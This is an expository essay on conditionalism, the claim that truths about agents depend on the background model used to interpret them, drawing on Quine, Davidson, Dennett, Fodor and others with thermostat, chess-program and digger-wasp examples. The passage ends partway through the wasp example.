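# Conditionalism about agents and the claim that what is true of an agent depends on the model used to interpret it

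## What conditionalism says about agents

Conditionalism is the view that a claim has a truth value only given certain background conditions, whether or not the speaker mentions them. David McFadzean developed the view in a run of blog essays in 2025. In November of that year he applied it to agents, by which he means systems that select actions according to how they expect the world to respond. The result is a thesis about statements such as "this animal models its surroundings" or "this program wants to win". Each is true or false only relative to a background model: the assumptions, concepts and distinctions with which an observer interprets the system. (The word has unrelated uses. Date (2017), in *The Righteous for the Unrighteous*, applies it to the Christian doctrine that God grants immortality only to the saved.)

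A thermostat illustrates the thesis. Suppose it is set to 20°C in a room at 16°C, and the heating is on. An observer can say both "It maps temperature readings to heating commands" and "It believes the room is cold." What must hold for each sentence to be true?

The sentence about mapping depends on only a few choices. An interpreter has to decide where the device ends and the room begins, and count the bending of a metal strip as a reading and the closing of a switch as a command. The interpreter can then check the sentence by warming and cooling the strip and watching the switch. The sentence is a functional description, meaning that it describes a system by what its parts and states do.

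The sentence about belief is an intentional description, an account of a system by what it believes, wants and intends. To give one, the observer has to treat the device as aiming for a room at 20°C and as having states that are about the room. The observer also needs a rule that pairs the bent strip with the content "the room is cold" rather than "the strip is cold" or "it is time for heat", since the strip bends the same way under all three. If someone holds a lit match near the strip, the heating goes off, though the room is as cold as before. The same physical event counts as normal operation under the functional description, because a high reading has produced the command that goes with high readings, but under the intentional description the thermostat has acquired a false belief.

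### Truth given an interpreter

McFadzean first set out the general doctrine in *Conditionalism*, an essay of 4 May 2025. He holds that only claims of the form "given X, Y" have truth values. He argues that nobody can judge a claim true without interpreting it, and that interpretation always draws on something outside the claim, such as the conventions of a language, a conceptual framework, a set of axioms, or the parameters of an observation. Speakers usually leave these conditions unsaid, but without any of them there is nothing to evaluate, so he concludes that unconditional truth is incoherent. He places the view near the holism of the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that statements are tested against evidence as a group. McFadzean goes further and denies that isolated statements have truth values.

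His stock example comes from *In Defence of Conditional Truth* (2025), a reply of 4 September to an essay by Alan S. Rome in the magazine Quillette. The statement "Water boils at 100°C" leaves out its conditions. The full claim is that pure water boils at 100°C at sea level, under standard atmospheric pressure, as measured by calibrated instruments. In Denver, a mile above the sea, water boils at about 95°C.

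That list contains two different kinds of condition. Pressure and purity are physical circumstances, and mentioning them just completes the speaker's sentence. Calibration is closer to interpretation, because it settles what "100°C" refers to. The two descriptions of the thermostat differ only in interpretation. The room, the strip and the switch are the same under both, so no further measurement would complete either description the way a barometer reading completes the sentence about water. Accepting the point about boiling water therefore doesn't commit anyone to a claim about agents.

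McFadzean means the doctrine to cover mathematics too. According to *Sequence 5*, a summary of nineteen of his essays on truth, "2 + 2 = 4" becomes "given Peano's axioms for arithmetic and the usual numerals, 2 + 2 = 4". The same summary puts the doctrine into a schema:

Truth(P) = Eval(I, P)

P is the pattern to interpret, such as a sentence, I is the interpreter, and Eval is the evaluation of P by I. The idea goes back to McFadzean's essay *Truth Machines* (1 November 2025), which treats running a computer program as an act of interpretation. Program I takes input P and produces output O, so O = I(P), and a different program may produce a quite different output from the same input. For example, an interpreter that reads numerals in base ten evaluates "11 is even" as false, because eleven is odd, while one that reads them in base three evaluates it as true, because 11 then stands for four.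 The two evaluations do not contradict each other, since they concern different numbers, and once the base is specified, the answer is fixed. McFadzean relies on this last point when he denies that conditionalism is relativism.

Eval may not return a value. McFadzean classes a pattern as nonsense when no interpreter gives it a defined truth value. Some interpreters are also better than others. In *Truth Machines*, a pattern acquires meaning when some compact interpreter can reconstruct it predictively. An observer might claim that the thermostat believes Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and supply a rule that pairs the bent strip with that content, but the rule would not predict anything about the heating.

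It is uncertain how closely these formulas follow McFadzean's own wording. *Axio Archive Study* (2026) is a set of February 2026 notes on his blog, Axio, by a note-taker who is described in *Axionic Agency Research* as "an AI studying the framework", a self-description. The notes mix quotation with paraphrase, and the schema appears in them without quotation marks. The statement that truth claims about agents depend on the background model used to interpret them also appears without quotation marks, and comes from the AI's summary in *Sequence 4* (2026).

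For claims about agents, the schema also leaves open whether I interprets the sentence or the device. Two observers can agree about what "believes" means and still disagree about whether to treat a thermostat as a believer, so I has to include a background model of the system as well as a reading of the words. If F is a functional background model and N is an intentional one, then Eval(F, "it maps readings to commands") and Eval(N, "it believes the room is cold") are both true. Eval(F, "it believes the room is cold") is most naturally treated as undefined, because F contains no concept of belief. Someone could also answer "false", but that is a much stronger view, on which the engineering account refutes the claim about belief.

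McFadzean's *The Symmetry of Belief* (3 November 2025) says that a thermostat believes the room is too cold only from the perspective of an observer who interprets its feedback loop as goal-directed. *Sequence 4*, however, reports that his essay from two weeks later holds that a thermostat has an internal model but does not believe the room is cold. As reported, this denial is incomplete by conditionalism's own standard because it doesn't mention an observer.

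*The Axionic Commitments*, dated 23 December 2025 and credited to McFadzean and the language model ChatGPT 5.2, restates conditionalism as a presupposition that "all truth claims, evaluations, and interpretations are conditional on background structure". Readers who reject it are outside the domain in which the framework applies, so they have not refuted it. Earlier, in May, McFadzean had argued that the alternative was incoherent. A presupposition is harder to attack than an argument, but it gives outsiders much less reason to agree.

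### Internal and external models

McFadzean applied conditionalism to agents in *Models, Beliefs, and Agents*, dated 17 November 2025, to remove an apparent contradiction in his own work. The day before, he had argued that control requires a model, relying on a theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) about what a good regulator must contain. In late October, he had argued that beliefs are properties of models of agents and that the agents themselves have none. These claims seem to conflict, because if a successful controller must contain a model of the room, and that model guides what the controller does, the model looks much like a set of beliefs about the room.

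"Model" has two senses here. An internal model is structure inside a system that lets it respond suitably to its surroundings. An external model is an observer's account of the system in terms of beliefs, desires and goals.

| | Internal model | External model |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Inside the agent | In the observer's account of the agent |
| Purpose | Enables the agent to act | Explains and predicts what the agent does |
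| Form | Any structure that keeps apart situations needing different responses, such as a molecular pathway or a neural circuit | Beliefs, desires and intentions, with contents an observer can put into words |
| Necessity | Required for agency | Optional |
| In the thermostat | The link from temperature to switch | "It believes the room is cold" |

McFadzean's biological example is the immune system. It tells pathogens apart and responds to them, so it has an internal model of them, but it doesn't believe anything. He generalizes the point to internal and external models: "An agent must possess the former but need not instantiate the latter."

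*Sequence 4* reports that on 19 November McFadzean defined a model as a structured representation that preserves the distinctions relevant to some task and maps situations to expectations. He counts even a lookup table, which is a fixed list of conditions and the action for each, although it does not help in situations missing from the list. A thermostat's table, for example, has only two rows. This definition is so broad that it is easy to find an internal model in every agent, and finding one is therefore not very informative.

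"External" is also slightly misleading, because the observer can be the agent. In *The Symmetry of Belief* McFadzean treats the sentence "I believe X" as part of a self-model that a person uses to predict their own responses, much as a chatbot predicts text. He sees only differences of degree between the two. The human self-model is embodied, includes itself, and is kept consistent over time by social training, while a chatbot's is thinner and easier to reset. Since a person's external model is in the same head as their internal one, the two have to be distinguished by role rather than location. Enabling action and explaining it also become harder to separate, since a person who thinks "I believe this bridge is safe" may walk across partly because of that thought.

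McFadzean had earlier located beliefs in the agent. *What Counts as a Belief* (10 June 2025) defines a belief as an agent's own assignment of a probability to a proposition, high enough to guide action. For example, a mugger claims to have a concealed weapon, and the victim hands over the wallet when confidence that the weapon is real rises past the point at which compliance is rational. This is close to the ordinary picture, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief discusses as representationalism, in which the mind contains beliefs as stored representations that help to cause behaviour. To reconcile the June view with the November one, McFadzean would have to say that the victim's probability is itself part of somebody's account of the victim. That position is possible, but it gives up what made the mugging a natural example, namely that the belief caused the victim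 to hand over the wallet.

Goals raise the same difficulty. In two December essays on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, McFadzean treats the agent as the interpreter of its own goals. *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025) gives the example of a system told in 1950 to "cure cancer". Medicine then treated cancer as one disease but now recognises hundreds, so a system that learned this would have to reconsider what counts as a cure. McFadzean infers from such cases that no goal keeps a fixed meaning as understanding grows. He concedes, however, that an agent could have stable goals if something besides learning fixed their meaning, such as a privileged set of categories. He had gone further three days earlier in *The Collapse of Fixed Goals* (2025), where he called an AI that single-mindedly maximises paperclips "a cognitively impossible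 agent". The cancer example supports the claim that learning alone does not fix what a goal means, but not the stronger claim that nothing else could.

### Dennett's three stances

For external models, McFadzean draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer predicts a system's behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, an observer predicts it from what the system's parts are for, assuming they work as they should. From the intentional stance, an observer treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever would best serve its desires if its beliefs were true. For example, an observer can predict that the thermostat will turn the heating on from the way two metals contract, from the thermostat's manual, or by supposing that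 the thermostat wants the room to be at 20°C and believes it is at 16°C. The sentence about mapping readings to commands belongs to the design stance.

Other writers have adopted the intentional stance without accepting a general theory of truth. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) builds a mathematical analogue of it for systems with inputs, outputs and some randomness, and defines what it means to interpret such a system as having states that are partly like beliefs and partly like desires. In the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, one participant takes up the statement that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system "is" an agent, and adds that the same is true of whether any X "is" Y. The addition is in effect McFadzean's doctrine of May 2025, but the statement about agents does not depend on it.

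### Three theses

McFadzean's essay of 17 November combines three theses, any of which could be false while the other two are true.

Dependence is the thesis that a claim about an agent is true or false only given a background model. It would be wrong if some such claims were true regardless of the observer's concepts. Representationalists think claims about belief are like this, because a representation is either in the head or it is not.

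Compatibility is the thesis that a functional and an intentional description of one system can both be correct. Many people who reject dependence will accept this, just as they accept that a table can be both oak and a wedding present. The thesis could fail only where the two descriptions lead to different predictions. When the match is under the thermostat, an observer who still says "it believes the room is cold" will wrongly expect heat. The content of the intentional description has to change when the switch does, and compatibility holds only between descriptions that both fit the behaviour.

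Asymmetry is the thesis that an agent must have an internal model but need not have an external one. It depends on both the theorem about regulators and a definition of "agent". McFadzean states it without qualification, but by his own doctrine it can be true only given some background model, in this case one on which agents are regulators. The LessWrong discussion instead uses "agent" to mean whatever an observer can usefully predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. On that definition, a system is an agent because a good external model of it is possible, and finding out whether it also has an internal model requires examining how it works inside.

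## Philosophical arguments that ascribing beliefs requires interpretation

The dependence thesis is much older than conditionalism. Between 1960 and 1991, W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett each defended a version of it for claims about meaning and belief. All three begin with what an interpreter can observe, but they disagree about how much remains undecided after the interpreter has observed everything observable.

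### Quine's untranslated language

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who must translate the language of an isolated people without dictionaries or bilingual helpers. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and records whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. Even recognising assent takes guesswork. If the speaker sometimes answers "Evet" and sometimes "Yok", the linguist can repeat the speaker's remarks back and infer that the more frequent reply probably means assent.

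Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence for a speaker as a pair of classes, the sensory stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it and those that would prompt dissent. If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have roughly the same stimulus meaning for their respective speakers, one translates the other as a whole sentence. He regarded this translation as an ordinary hypothesis that further observation could refute.

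The word "gavagai" is harder to translate than the sentence containing it. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit stage, a brief slice of a rabbit's life, so a speaker who assents in the presence of one assents in the presence of the other. Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit by a log and, a minute later, to the same animal under a bush, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The speaker says yes. Two stages a minute apart are different stages, so the answer rules out "rabbit stage" only if the linguist's phrase is translated as "is the same as". A second translation manual can translate that phrase differently.

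| | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai" | Rabbit | Rabbit stage |
| The phrase between the two | "is the same as" | "is a stage of the same animal as" |
| True answer if one rabbit moved | Yes | Yes |
| True answer if there were two rabbits | No | No |

Quine's general argument runs as follows.

1. A translator's evidence consists of the stimulations that reach speakers and their dispositions to respond.
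2. This evidence settles the translation of some whole sentences, but not of the words in them.
3. To translate the words, and through them all other sentences, the translator must adopt analytical hypotheses, which are rules that pair foreign words and constructions with words and constructions at home.
4. Rival sets of analytical hypotheses can fit every speech disposition and still give incompatible translations of many sentences.
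5. Nothing except speech dispositions could make one set correct.
6. Therefore a translation of those sentences is correct only relative to a set of analytical hypotheses.

Quine's claim that rival translation manuals can fit all the evidence is less secure than he made it sound. He gave no complete example, explaining that producing one would mean translating an entire language again. The two manuals for "gavagai" show that changing the translation of one word can compensate for changing the translation of another, but not that this works across an entire language.

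More depends on the fifth premise, because without it the argument shows only underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible interpretations equally well, though one of them might still be right. Quine denied that there was "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". He considered the objection that a sentence and its correct translation correspond to the same neural condition in a bilingual's brain. He granted this, but replied that a second bilingual could pair the sentences differently and still speak each language exactly as the first does. This reply shows that a bilingual can't settle which translation is correct, but it doesn't show that the original speaker's brain contains nothing that favours rabbits over rabbit stages. To rule that out, Quine relied on his view that people learn language entirely from public cues, which someone who thinks that meaning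 depends on inner representations will not grant.

In his lecture "Ontological Relativity" (1968), Quine concluded that asking what "gavagai" refers to makes sense only relative to a background language into which someone translates it, much as asking where an object is makes sense only relative to a system of coordinates. He applied this to a speaker's own language too, though he thought that in practice people stop asking what their words refer to and take them at face value.

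Quine also compared translation with truth in general. He agreed that a sentence is true only within some theory or conceptual scheme, but thought this made little difference because people always work inside some theory and the scheme rarely changes. He thought translation was different because people wonder what a foreigner meant before they have adopted any translation manual. His argument therefore supports conditionalism about agents more than it supports McFadzean's general doctrine, because two interpreters of one speaker may have different manuals, while people hardly ever question the scheme behind "water boils at 100°C".

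### Davidson on belief and meaning

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson extended the problem from translation to belief. His example is Kurt, who says "Es regnet". An interpreter wants a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence of Kurt's language is true. For example, "Es regnet" is true as spoken by a person at a time if and only if it is raining near that person at that time. The interpreter's evidence is the circumstances in which Kurt holds various sentences true. An interpreter can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what it means.

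1. People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe.
2. The interpreter observes only the joint result.
3. The interpreter can therefore save a wrong account of the meanings by adjusting the account of the beliefs, and the other way round.
4. To make progress, the interpreter must hold the beliefs steady by assuming that they are mostly consistent and mostly true, as the interpreter sees the truth.
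5. Therefore every ascription of belief to a speaker rests on standards of consistency and truth that the interpreter supplies.

The assumption in the fourth step is the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Donald Davidson* divides it into a principle of coherence, which concerns how beliefs fit together, and a principle of correspondence, which concerns how they fit the world.

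A small model from Marti (2016), in *Interpreting Linguistic Behavior with Possible World Models*, makes the interdependence exact. Let *w* be a situation in which it is raining and *v* one in which it is not. B is the set of situations that the speaker considers possible, and I(p) is the set of situations in which sentence p is true. The link between speech and belief is

the speaker accepts p if and only if B ⊆ I(p),

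which says that she accepts a sentence exactly when it is true in every situation she considers possible.

Suppose she accepts the sentence "Pui pui". One solution is B = {w} and I(p) = {w}, where she believes that it is raining and the sentence means that it is raining. Another is B = {v} and I(p) = {v}, where she believes that it is dry and the sentence means that it is dry. Now suppose she is walking through rain and getting wet. Marti allows the interpreter to assume that people believe what they perceive, so B = {w}, which rules out the second solution. The sentence could still be true in all weathers, with I(p) = {w, v}. But if she does not accept it on a dry day, when B = {v}, then *v* cannot belong to I(p). So I(p) = {w}, and "Pui pui" means that it is raining.

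The answer is unique, but it depends on the assumption about perception. An interpreter who assumed that she always gets the weather backwards would set B = {v} on the wet day and B = {w} on the dry one. The same observations would then give the unique solution I(p) = {v}, so "Pui pui" would mean that it is dry.

Even combined with what she accepts, what she does can leave her beliefs unclear. Marti points out that a person who puts on a rain jacket instead of a pullover may expect rain, or may just like the colour of the jacket. The interpreter now has to separate belief from desire as well as from meaning, a problem that formal versions of the intentional stance make precise. An interpreter could also examine her eyes and brain. As Marti notes, David Lewis's version of radical interpretation starts from all the physical facts about a person, and such facts might well discredit the theory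 that she sees the weather backwards. How much an interpreter has to rely on charity therefore depends on what evidence the interpreter may use.

Davidson thought interpretation required charity. If someone supposedly believed that rabbits were made of stone, grew on trees and were larger than houses, an interpreter would have no reason to say these beliefs were about rabbits. This is a good argument that a person needs many true beliefs about a thing to have any beliefs about it, but it doesn't show that the interpreter's own opinions are the right measure of which beliefs are true.

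### Different numbers for one temperature

Davidson was not alarmed by the remaining freedom in choosing an interpretation. In a 1989 lecture, which Dennett quotes at length in *Real Patterns* (1991), he compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. Air at 0°C is also at 32°F, and the formula F = 9C/5 + 32 converts any Celsius reading to Fahrenheit, but having two scales does not make temperature unreal. Davidson thought that different sets of the interpreter's sentences can likewise capture one person's thoughts equally well.

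The comparison suggests that two interpretations differ harmlessly if a general rule converts each ascription under one into an ascription under the other, and if both lead to the same predictions. The rabbit and rabbit-stage manuals meet both conditions, at least in the worked example. Someone using either manual would expect the same answers from the speaker, and saying which manual is in use is like writing "C" or "F" after a temperature.

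Some differences between interpretations are unlike the difference between two temperature scales. Quine allowed that two translation manuals might translate one foreign sentence into sentences of the translator's language with opposite truth values, provided that no stimulation would prompt assent to either. The speaker would then be right under one manual and mistaken under the other, whereas a change of scale never makes a correct thermometer faulty. Physics also explains what the two temperature scales have in common, but there is no agreed account of what stays the same between interpretations of an agent's beliefs. Dennett called the comparison flawed because two good interpretations may predict different behaviour.

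### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, tried to reconcile the role of interpretation in ascribing beliefs with the objectivity of those ascriptions. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether the stance would predict a system's behaviour is an objective matter. On his account, any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense. Its beliefs are those that the most predictive interpretation ascribes to it.

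Someone could ascribe to a lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett did not count the lectern as a believer, because the ascription gives no predictive power that the observer did not already have. He also imagined Martians who can predict every movement on Earth from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when she orders 500 shares of General Motors. If that were all they saw, they would miss the fact that countless other movements, by her or by somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market, which is true whether or not any Martian is interested in it.

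Dennett's *Real Patterns* gives a test for whether a pattern is real. Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots each, all by repeating ten black dots followed by ten white ones, and added different amounts of random noise, from very little in one frame to enough in another that the pattern disappeared. Transmitting a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

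Take a frame with nine wrong dots. The sender can state the rule and list the exceptions. Locating one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so the exceptions cost about 90 bits and the saving is enormous. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a list of 225 exceptions would cost over 2,000 bits, which is worse than no rule at all. A more efficient code, however, needs only

−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.81 bits per dot,

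or about 730 bits for the frame, plus a few for the rule. The pattern is still real by Dennett's test. When every dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the figure rises to one bit per dot and the rule saves nothing, even though the same program printed the frame.

Whether a description is shorter also depends on the code. Somebody could name one frame "F" and transmit it as a single letter. Dennett answered that a description has to belong to a general system, and a system with a name for every possible frame needs names as long as the dot-by-dot list. This requirement rules out the single-letter trick but still leaves a choice among general codes, which matters little for large bodies of data but can matter a great deal for small ones. The test is also easy to pass. The philosopher of science McAllister observes that any body of data contains many patterns, which raises the question of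 how to identify those that are evidence of something in the world. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion, on which a system really has a pattern only if a short program can compute the interpretation used to find it there. A rule that interprets a wall's vibrations as chess moves would presumably need a separate clause for every move, and so would fail this criterion.

#### Two observers of Ella

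Several patterns can pass the test in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown both get rich by betting on the next dot. Jones uses the simple rule and allows for many errors. Brown has noticed some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate more.

Dennett then had the two interpreters explain a person, Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree in outline but differ in detail, and occasionally lead to opposite predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. As an invented example, suppose that they agree on 88 of 100 predictions and are right about 84 of those. Each is right about six of the other twelve, so each is right 90 times in total. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can use those mistakes to improve. Dennett concluded that there need be no deeper fact that makes one account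 the true description of Ella's beliefs, and that the choice between them is a practical one.

This difference is much more serious than one between temperature scales, since no conversion rule turns a prediction that Ella will do something into a prediction that she won't. A third observer who consults both accounts would also do better than Brown or Jones. This observer can be about 95 per cent confident in the 88 cases where the accounts agree, and can give each prediction an even chance in the other twelve. Brown and Jones, who do not know which cases are which, are 90 per cent confident throughout. So Dennett's example supports the claim that neither account is uniquely correct, but it gives less support to treating them as two equally good final answers. The third observer has reason to say that Ella has no settled belief on the disputed points, or that an interpreter cannot discern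 one from the intentional stance.

Dennett admitted that a close look at the last moments before Ella acted would favour one prediction, but this requires leaving the intentional stance for a more detailed level of description. He also denied that every interpretation is acceptable. An interpretation is bad if defending it requires saying that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, because of some fantasy that itself needs explaining.

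Rival interpretations may be rare for complicated creatures. Dennett pointed out that a thermostat has no concept of heat. An observer can ascribe to it only a belief that some A is too F, because the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. If the thermostat also had eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, there would be far fewer other roles it could fill. Dennett thought the danger of radically different but equally good interpretations of human beings was negligible in practice, though it never disappears in principle. If so, the background model matters most for simple systems, whose beliefs few people care about.

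### McFadzean's stronger claim

McFadzean goes further than Dennett by claiming that beliefs belong to models of agents rather than to the agents themselves. Dennett holds that an observer needs the intentional stance to discern a belief, but that the belief belongs to the system whose behaviour has the relevant pattern.

Dennett's and McFadzean's views differ about a fox on an island that nobody has ever visited. For Dennett, the fox believes that there are voles under the snow if the best interpretation anyone could give of it includes that belief. As McFadzean words his view, the fox has no beliefs unless it has a model of itself as an agent or some other creature has a model of it. He could reply that he means possible models as well as actual ones. His claim would then be almost the same as Dennett's, and denying that agents have beliefs would be an odd way to express it.

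Also, even if observers find beliefs by modelling, it does not follow that beliefs exist only in models. A map of Egypt represents the Nile with a blue line, but the river itself is in Egypt. Likewise, an observer's model of the fox includes an ascribed belief, which leaves open whether the fox has that belief. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is an abstract point that physicists calculate, but it still belongs to the chair, and its position determines whether the chair tips over.

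McFadzean's wording is in some ways closer to that of Richard Rorty, who, according to Dennett, located the pattern only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett objected that this view leaves no difference between everyday psychology and astrology, even though people can get rich by betting on the patterns of everyday psychology, while the only way to get rich from astrology's patterns is to sell them. McFadzean can accept this objection, because he too holds that a good interpretation must predict successfully. But the predictions succeed or fail because of something about the agent, and it is hard to see why "belief" should not be a name for that.

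### Fodor's inner representations

Jerry Fodor held that the word "belief" names something more definite in the agent, namely representations in the brain that are written in a language of thought and cause behaviour. Dennett compares this kind of realism to the ordinary view of viruses, on which an observer may guess well or badly whether a person has one, but whether the person has it is a fact about what is inside them. Fodor argues for his view by inference to the best explanation.

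1. Everyday talk of beliefs and desires predicts behaviour very well, and it treats beliefs as causes.
2. Thoughts have parts that recombine. Anyone who can think that Ann owes Bob money can think that Bob owes Ann money, and people draw conclusions that follow from the form of what they believe.
3. The best explanation is that a belief is an inner state with sentence-like parts, and that the brain operates on these states according to their form.
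4. Therefore whether a person has a given belief depends on what is in the person's head, and not on any observer's stance.

If this is right, what an agent believes does not depend in any interesting sense on the model used to interpret it. A conditionalist could still say that "Ella believes that it is raining" is true only given what the English words mean, but the same applies to "Ella has measles".

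Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, disputed what Dennett had described as an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, but people cannot do without talking about them. The causal point is a fairly strong objection to that view. In McFadzean's mugging example, something in the victim causes the victim to hand over the wallet, and a useful description in someone else's head does not.

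Dennett replied that a pattern in behaviour can have causal power. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a crowd in New York and a smaller one in Tokyo, and what the sign means to its readers predicts its effect much better than the colour of its lettering does. Changing the meaning changes the size of the crowd, and scientists ordinarily test for causes by making changes of this kind. A follower of Fodor can accept this and still ask what the meaning changes inside the passers-by.

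Whether that something resembles a sentence is an empirical question. Dennett thought it was beyond doubt that the stance finds a real pattern in behaviour, but he treated the claim that a similar pattern inside the brain produces it as a separate one. In 1981 he expected some version of this second claim to prove correct, mainly because a finite brain copes with an almost unlimited variety of situations, and language was the only known system of representation that could do as much. Ten years later he was more sceptical. To show that a sharp pattern does not need a sharp cause, he started with dots scattered loosely around five positions and repeatedly recoloured all the dots in a small, randomly placed window to match the majority. Crisp black bars emerged, though no step specified a bar. Beliefs might look like distinct sentences only because people report them in words.

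Another reply, which goes back to Quine, is that even if neuroscientists found sentences in the head, they would still have to work out what those sentences meant. Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, uses this point against Fodor, quoting Hilary Putnam's remark that mental representations need interpretation as much as other signs do. Fodor's answer was that a representation gets its content from its causal connections with the world, without any interpreter. But whenever a rabbit causes an inner symbol to occur, a rabbit stage is there too, so causal connection by itself doesn't determine which of the two the symbol represents. Finding inner representations would eliminate many interpretations that fit the behaviour, but it would not by itself supply the interpretation map, the rule that assigns a belief to each internal state.

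### Charity towards poor reasoners

Charity and the intentional stance both treat the agent as rational, but real agents are only partly rational. Dennett recommended starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards. The observer first assumes that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs and never believe a contradiction. Jago objects that this ascribes far too many beliefs. It would mean that a student who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory already believes every theorem, and that every first-year student would get full marks in the logic examination.

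Jago asks how the revision is supposed to solve this problem. The logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed measuring an agent's competence by the greatest number of nested quantifiers ("for every ... there is some ...") the agent can handle. But this limit doesn't apply to sentences without quantifiers, so the agent still knows every truth of elementary propositional logic, however long. The measure also sets the same limit for every subject, whereas a mathematician may prove a hard theorem in one field and miss an easy consequence in another.

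Jago instead has the observer begin with what the agent assents to and directly perceives, and then add only what the agent could infer in a limited number of steps. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work. She sees black clouds, thinks that black clouds mean rain, and thinks that an umbrella keeps one dry in the rain. The observer ascribes two steps of reasoning to her, the first to "it will rain" and the second to "an umbrella will keep me dry". Together with a wish to stay dry, these conclusions explain why she took the umbrella. Jago also excludes inferences that are irrelevant to the matter in hand, to account for people who reason well about some subjects and badly about others.

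If the limit on the steps falls in the wrong place, the observer will ascribe to someone the beliefs "it is Monday" and "if it is Monday, the museum is shut" but not the belief that the museum is shut. Jago accepts this awkward result, comparing belief to vague predicates such as "red", where any exact boundary is somewhat artificial. The computer scientist John McCarthy had argued similarly in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to demand a definition that settles whether they apply in every possible state of the world.

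With these replies, an observer can still ascribe beliefs to poor reasoners, but has more to decide. Davidson's interpreter had to assume that the speaker was rational, while Jago's has to choose which rules of inference the agent uses, how many steps to allow and which inferences count as relevant. Experiments on how the agent reasons can guide the first two choices. But Jago says that the degree of rationality depends partly on what the observer wants to explain, so two observers with different purposes may set different limits on what the agent believes.

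## Simple cases in which two descriptions of one system are both correct

Jago's two observers both describe a person in terms of belief, though they may disagree about how much the person believes. McFadzean's compatibility thesis instead concerns an observer who explains a system by what it believes and wants, and another who explains it by what its parts do. Simple systems make good test cases because someone can usually write down what the parts do and check whether the two observers expect the same behaviour.

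### A chess program that wants to protect its queen

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that to understand an information-processing system, we have to explain it at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents its inputs and outputs, and what procedure it uses to turn one into the other. The implementation level concerns the hardware that carries out the procedure. A cash register, for example, adds up prices because the sum is what the customer owes. It may do this by adding decimal digits column by column, and it may carry out that procedure with cogs or a chip.

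A simple chess program can be described at three levels. At the computational level, it finds the move that leads to the best position it can force within the next four moves. At the algorithmic level, it tries every legal move, every reply and so on, and scores the resulting positions by adding up points, such as 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook and 1,000 for checkmate. At the implementation level, transistors switch on and off.

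An opponent's remark that the program "wants to protect its queen" is closest to the computational level, though it doesn't match any of these levels exactly, because it is about what the moves achieve and not how the program finds them. Suppose a knight attacks the queen. Moving the queen to safety leaves the score unchanged, while capturing a rook and losing the queen changes it by 5 − 9 = −4, so the program moves the queen, as the opponent expected. If a programmer then lowers the queen's value from 9 to 4, capturing the rook changes the score by 5 − 4 = +1, and the program gives up its queen. Both descriptions were correct before the programmer's change, and both have to be revised after it.

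It can also be correct to say that a program believes something when nothing in its code corresponds to that belief. Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The program contained no such rule. Its tendency to bring the queen out early came from many of its parts working together.

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett pointed out that the two kinds of description go wrong in different ways. A prediction based on the program's design fails if a component breaks. A prediction based on what would be rational fails in that case too, and also if the design is poor. For example, a program that looks four moves ahead will fall for a trap that wins its queen on the sixth move. Someone who works through the search will predict the blunder, but someone who assumes the program wants to protect its queen will not, unless they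 also allow for how few moves ahead it looks. Dennett saw no inconsistency in the same person adopting the intentional stance to play against the program, the design stance to redesign it and the physical stance to repair it.

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, described how engineers build logical elements out of transistors, machine instructions out of logical elements and programming languages out of instructions. Someone working at one of these levels can ignore everything below it, because the variables at that level determine what happens. McCarthy observed that the higher level at which people ascribe beliefs and goals is, by contrast, always incomplete and cannot fully predict behaviour. An intentional description can therefore be correct for most purposes and still fail to predict behaviour that could be worked out from the program's listing.

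### The wasp that inspects her burrow

The digger wasp *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside and then comes out to pull the cricket in. According to a popular story, if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and she will do this for as long as the experimenter keeps moving it. McFadzean uses her as an example of an agent whose behaviour a lookup table captures. As *Sequence 4* reports, the table has three rows:

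- If the prey is near the entrance, drag it to the entrance.
- If the prey is at the entrance and the nest is uninspected, go in.
- If the nest is inspected, fetch the prey.

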